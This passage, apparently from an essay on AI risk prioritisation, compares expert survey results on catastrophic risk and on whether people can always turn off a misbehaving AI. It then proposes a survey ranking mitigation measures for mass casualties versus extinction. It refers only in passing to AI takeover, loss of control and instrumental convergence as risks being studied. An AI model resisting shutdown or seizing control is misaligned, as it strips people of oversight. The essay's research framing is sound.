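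The choice of experts matters at least as much as the definition. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers rated their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated at an average of 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. For the claim that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, the averages were 1.3, 2.9 and 2.7 respectively. The safety researchers' averages come from only around ten people, less than a tenth of respondents, but gaps that wide are hard to attribute to chance. A panel made up mostly of safety researchers would probably give AI takeover a high probability and therefore rank alignment research highly, while a panel of industry engineers might do neither.

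Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field found that 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The usual argument for AI takeover depends on this concept, so these respondents can't have weighed that argument, though some will still reject it once they learn it.

### The survey nobody has done

No published survey seems to have asked the same experts to rank the same measures both for preventing mass casualties and for preventing extinction. Uuk and colleagues covered individual measures but left out loss of control. Saeri and colleagues covered both weapons and misalignment but not individual measures, which they suggest rating in a separate Delphi study. O'Brien and colleagues included research areas and a budget but used only one definition of harm. An earlier survey by Schuett and colleagues, from 2023,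 covered safety practices for AGI but didn't divide them by risk.

Filling the gap wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could take ten or so measures, each with a stated budget and a description of what the money buys, and ask every expert how far each measure would lower the chance that AI kills more than a million people in the next ten years, and how far it would lower the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both estimates are needed because some measures, such as refuges, could lower the second chance without changing the first.

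Experts should also give their starting estimates of both dangers. Otherwise, someone who ranks alignment research last because takeover seems impossible would look the same as someone who fears takeover but thinks the research won't work.

The panel would need superforecasters as well as specialists, and many more than three or four people rating each measure. Half the panel should answer the extinction question first, because people who have just ranked a list for one purpose may repeat the order for the other out of habit. If the rankings for mass casualties and extinction were still similar, both among people who fear takeover and among people who don't, that would be the best evidence yet that a funder can put off choosing between the two aims.
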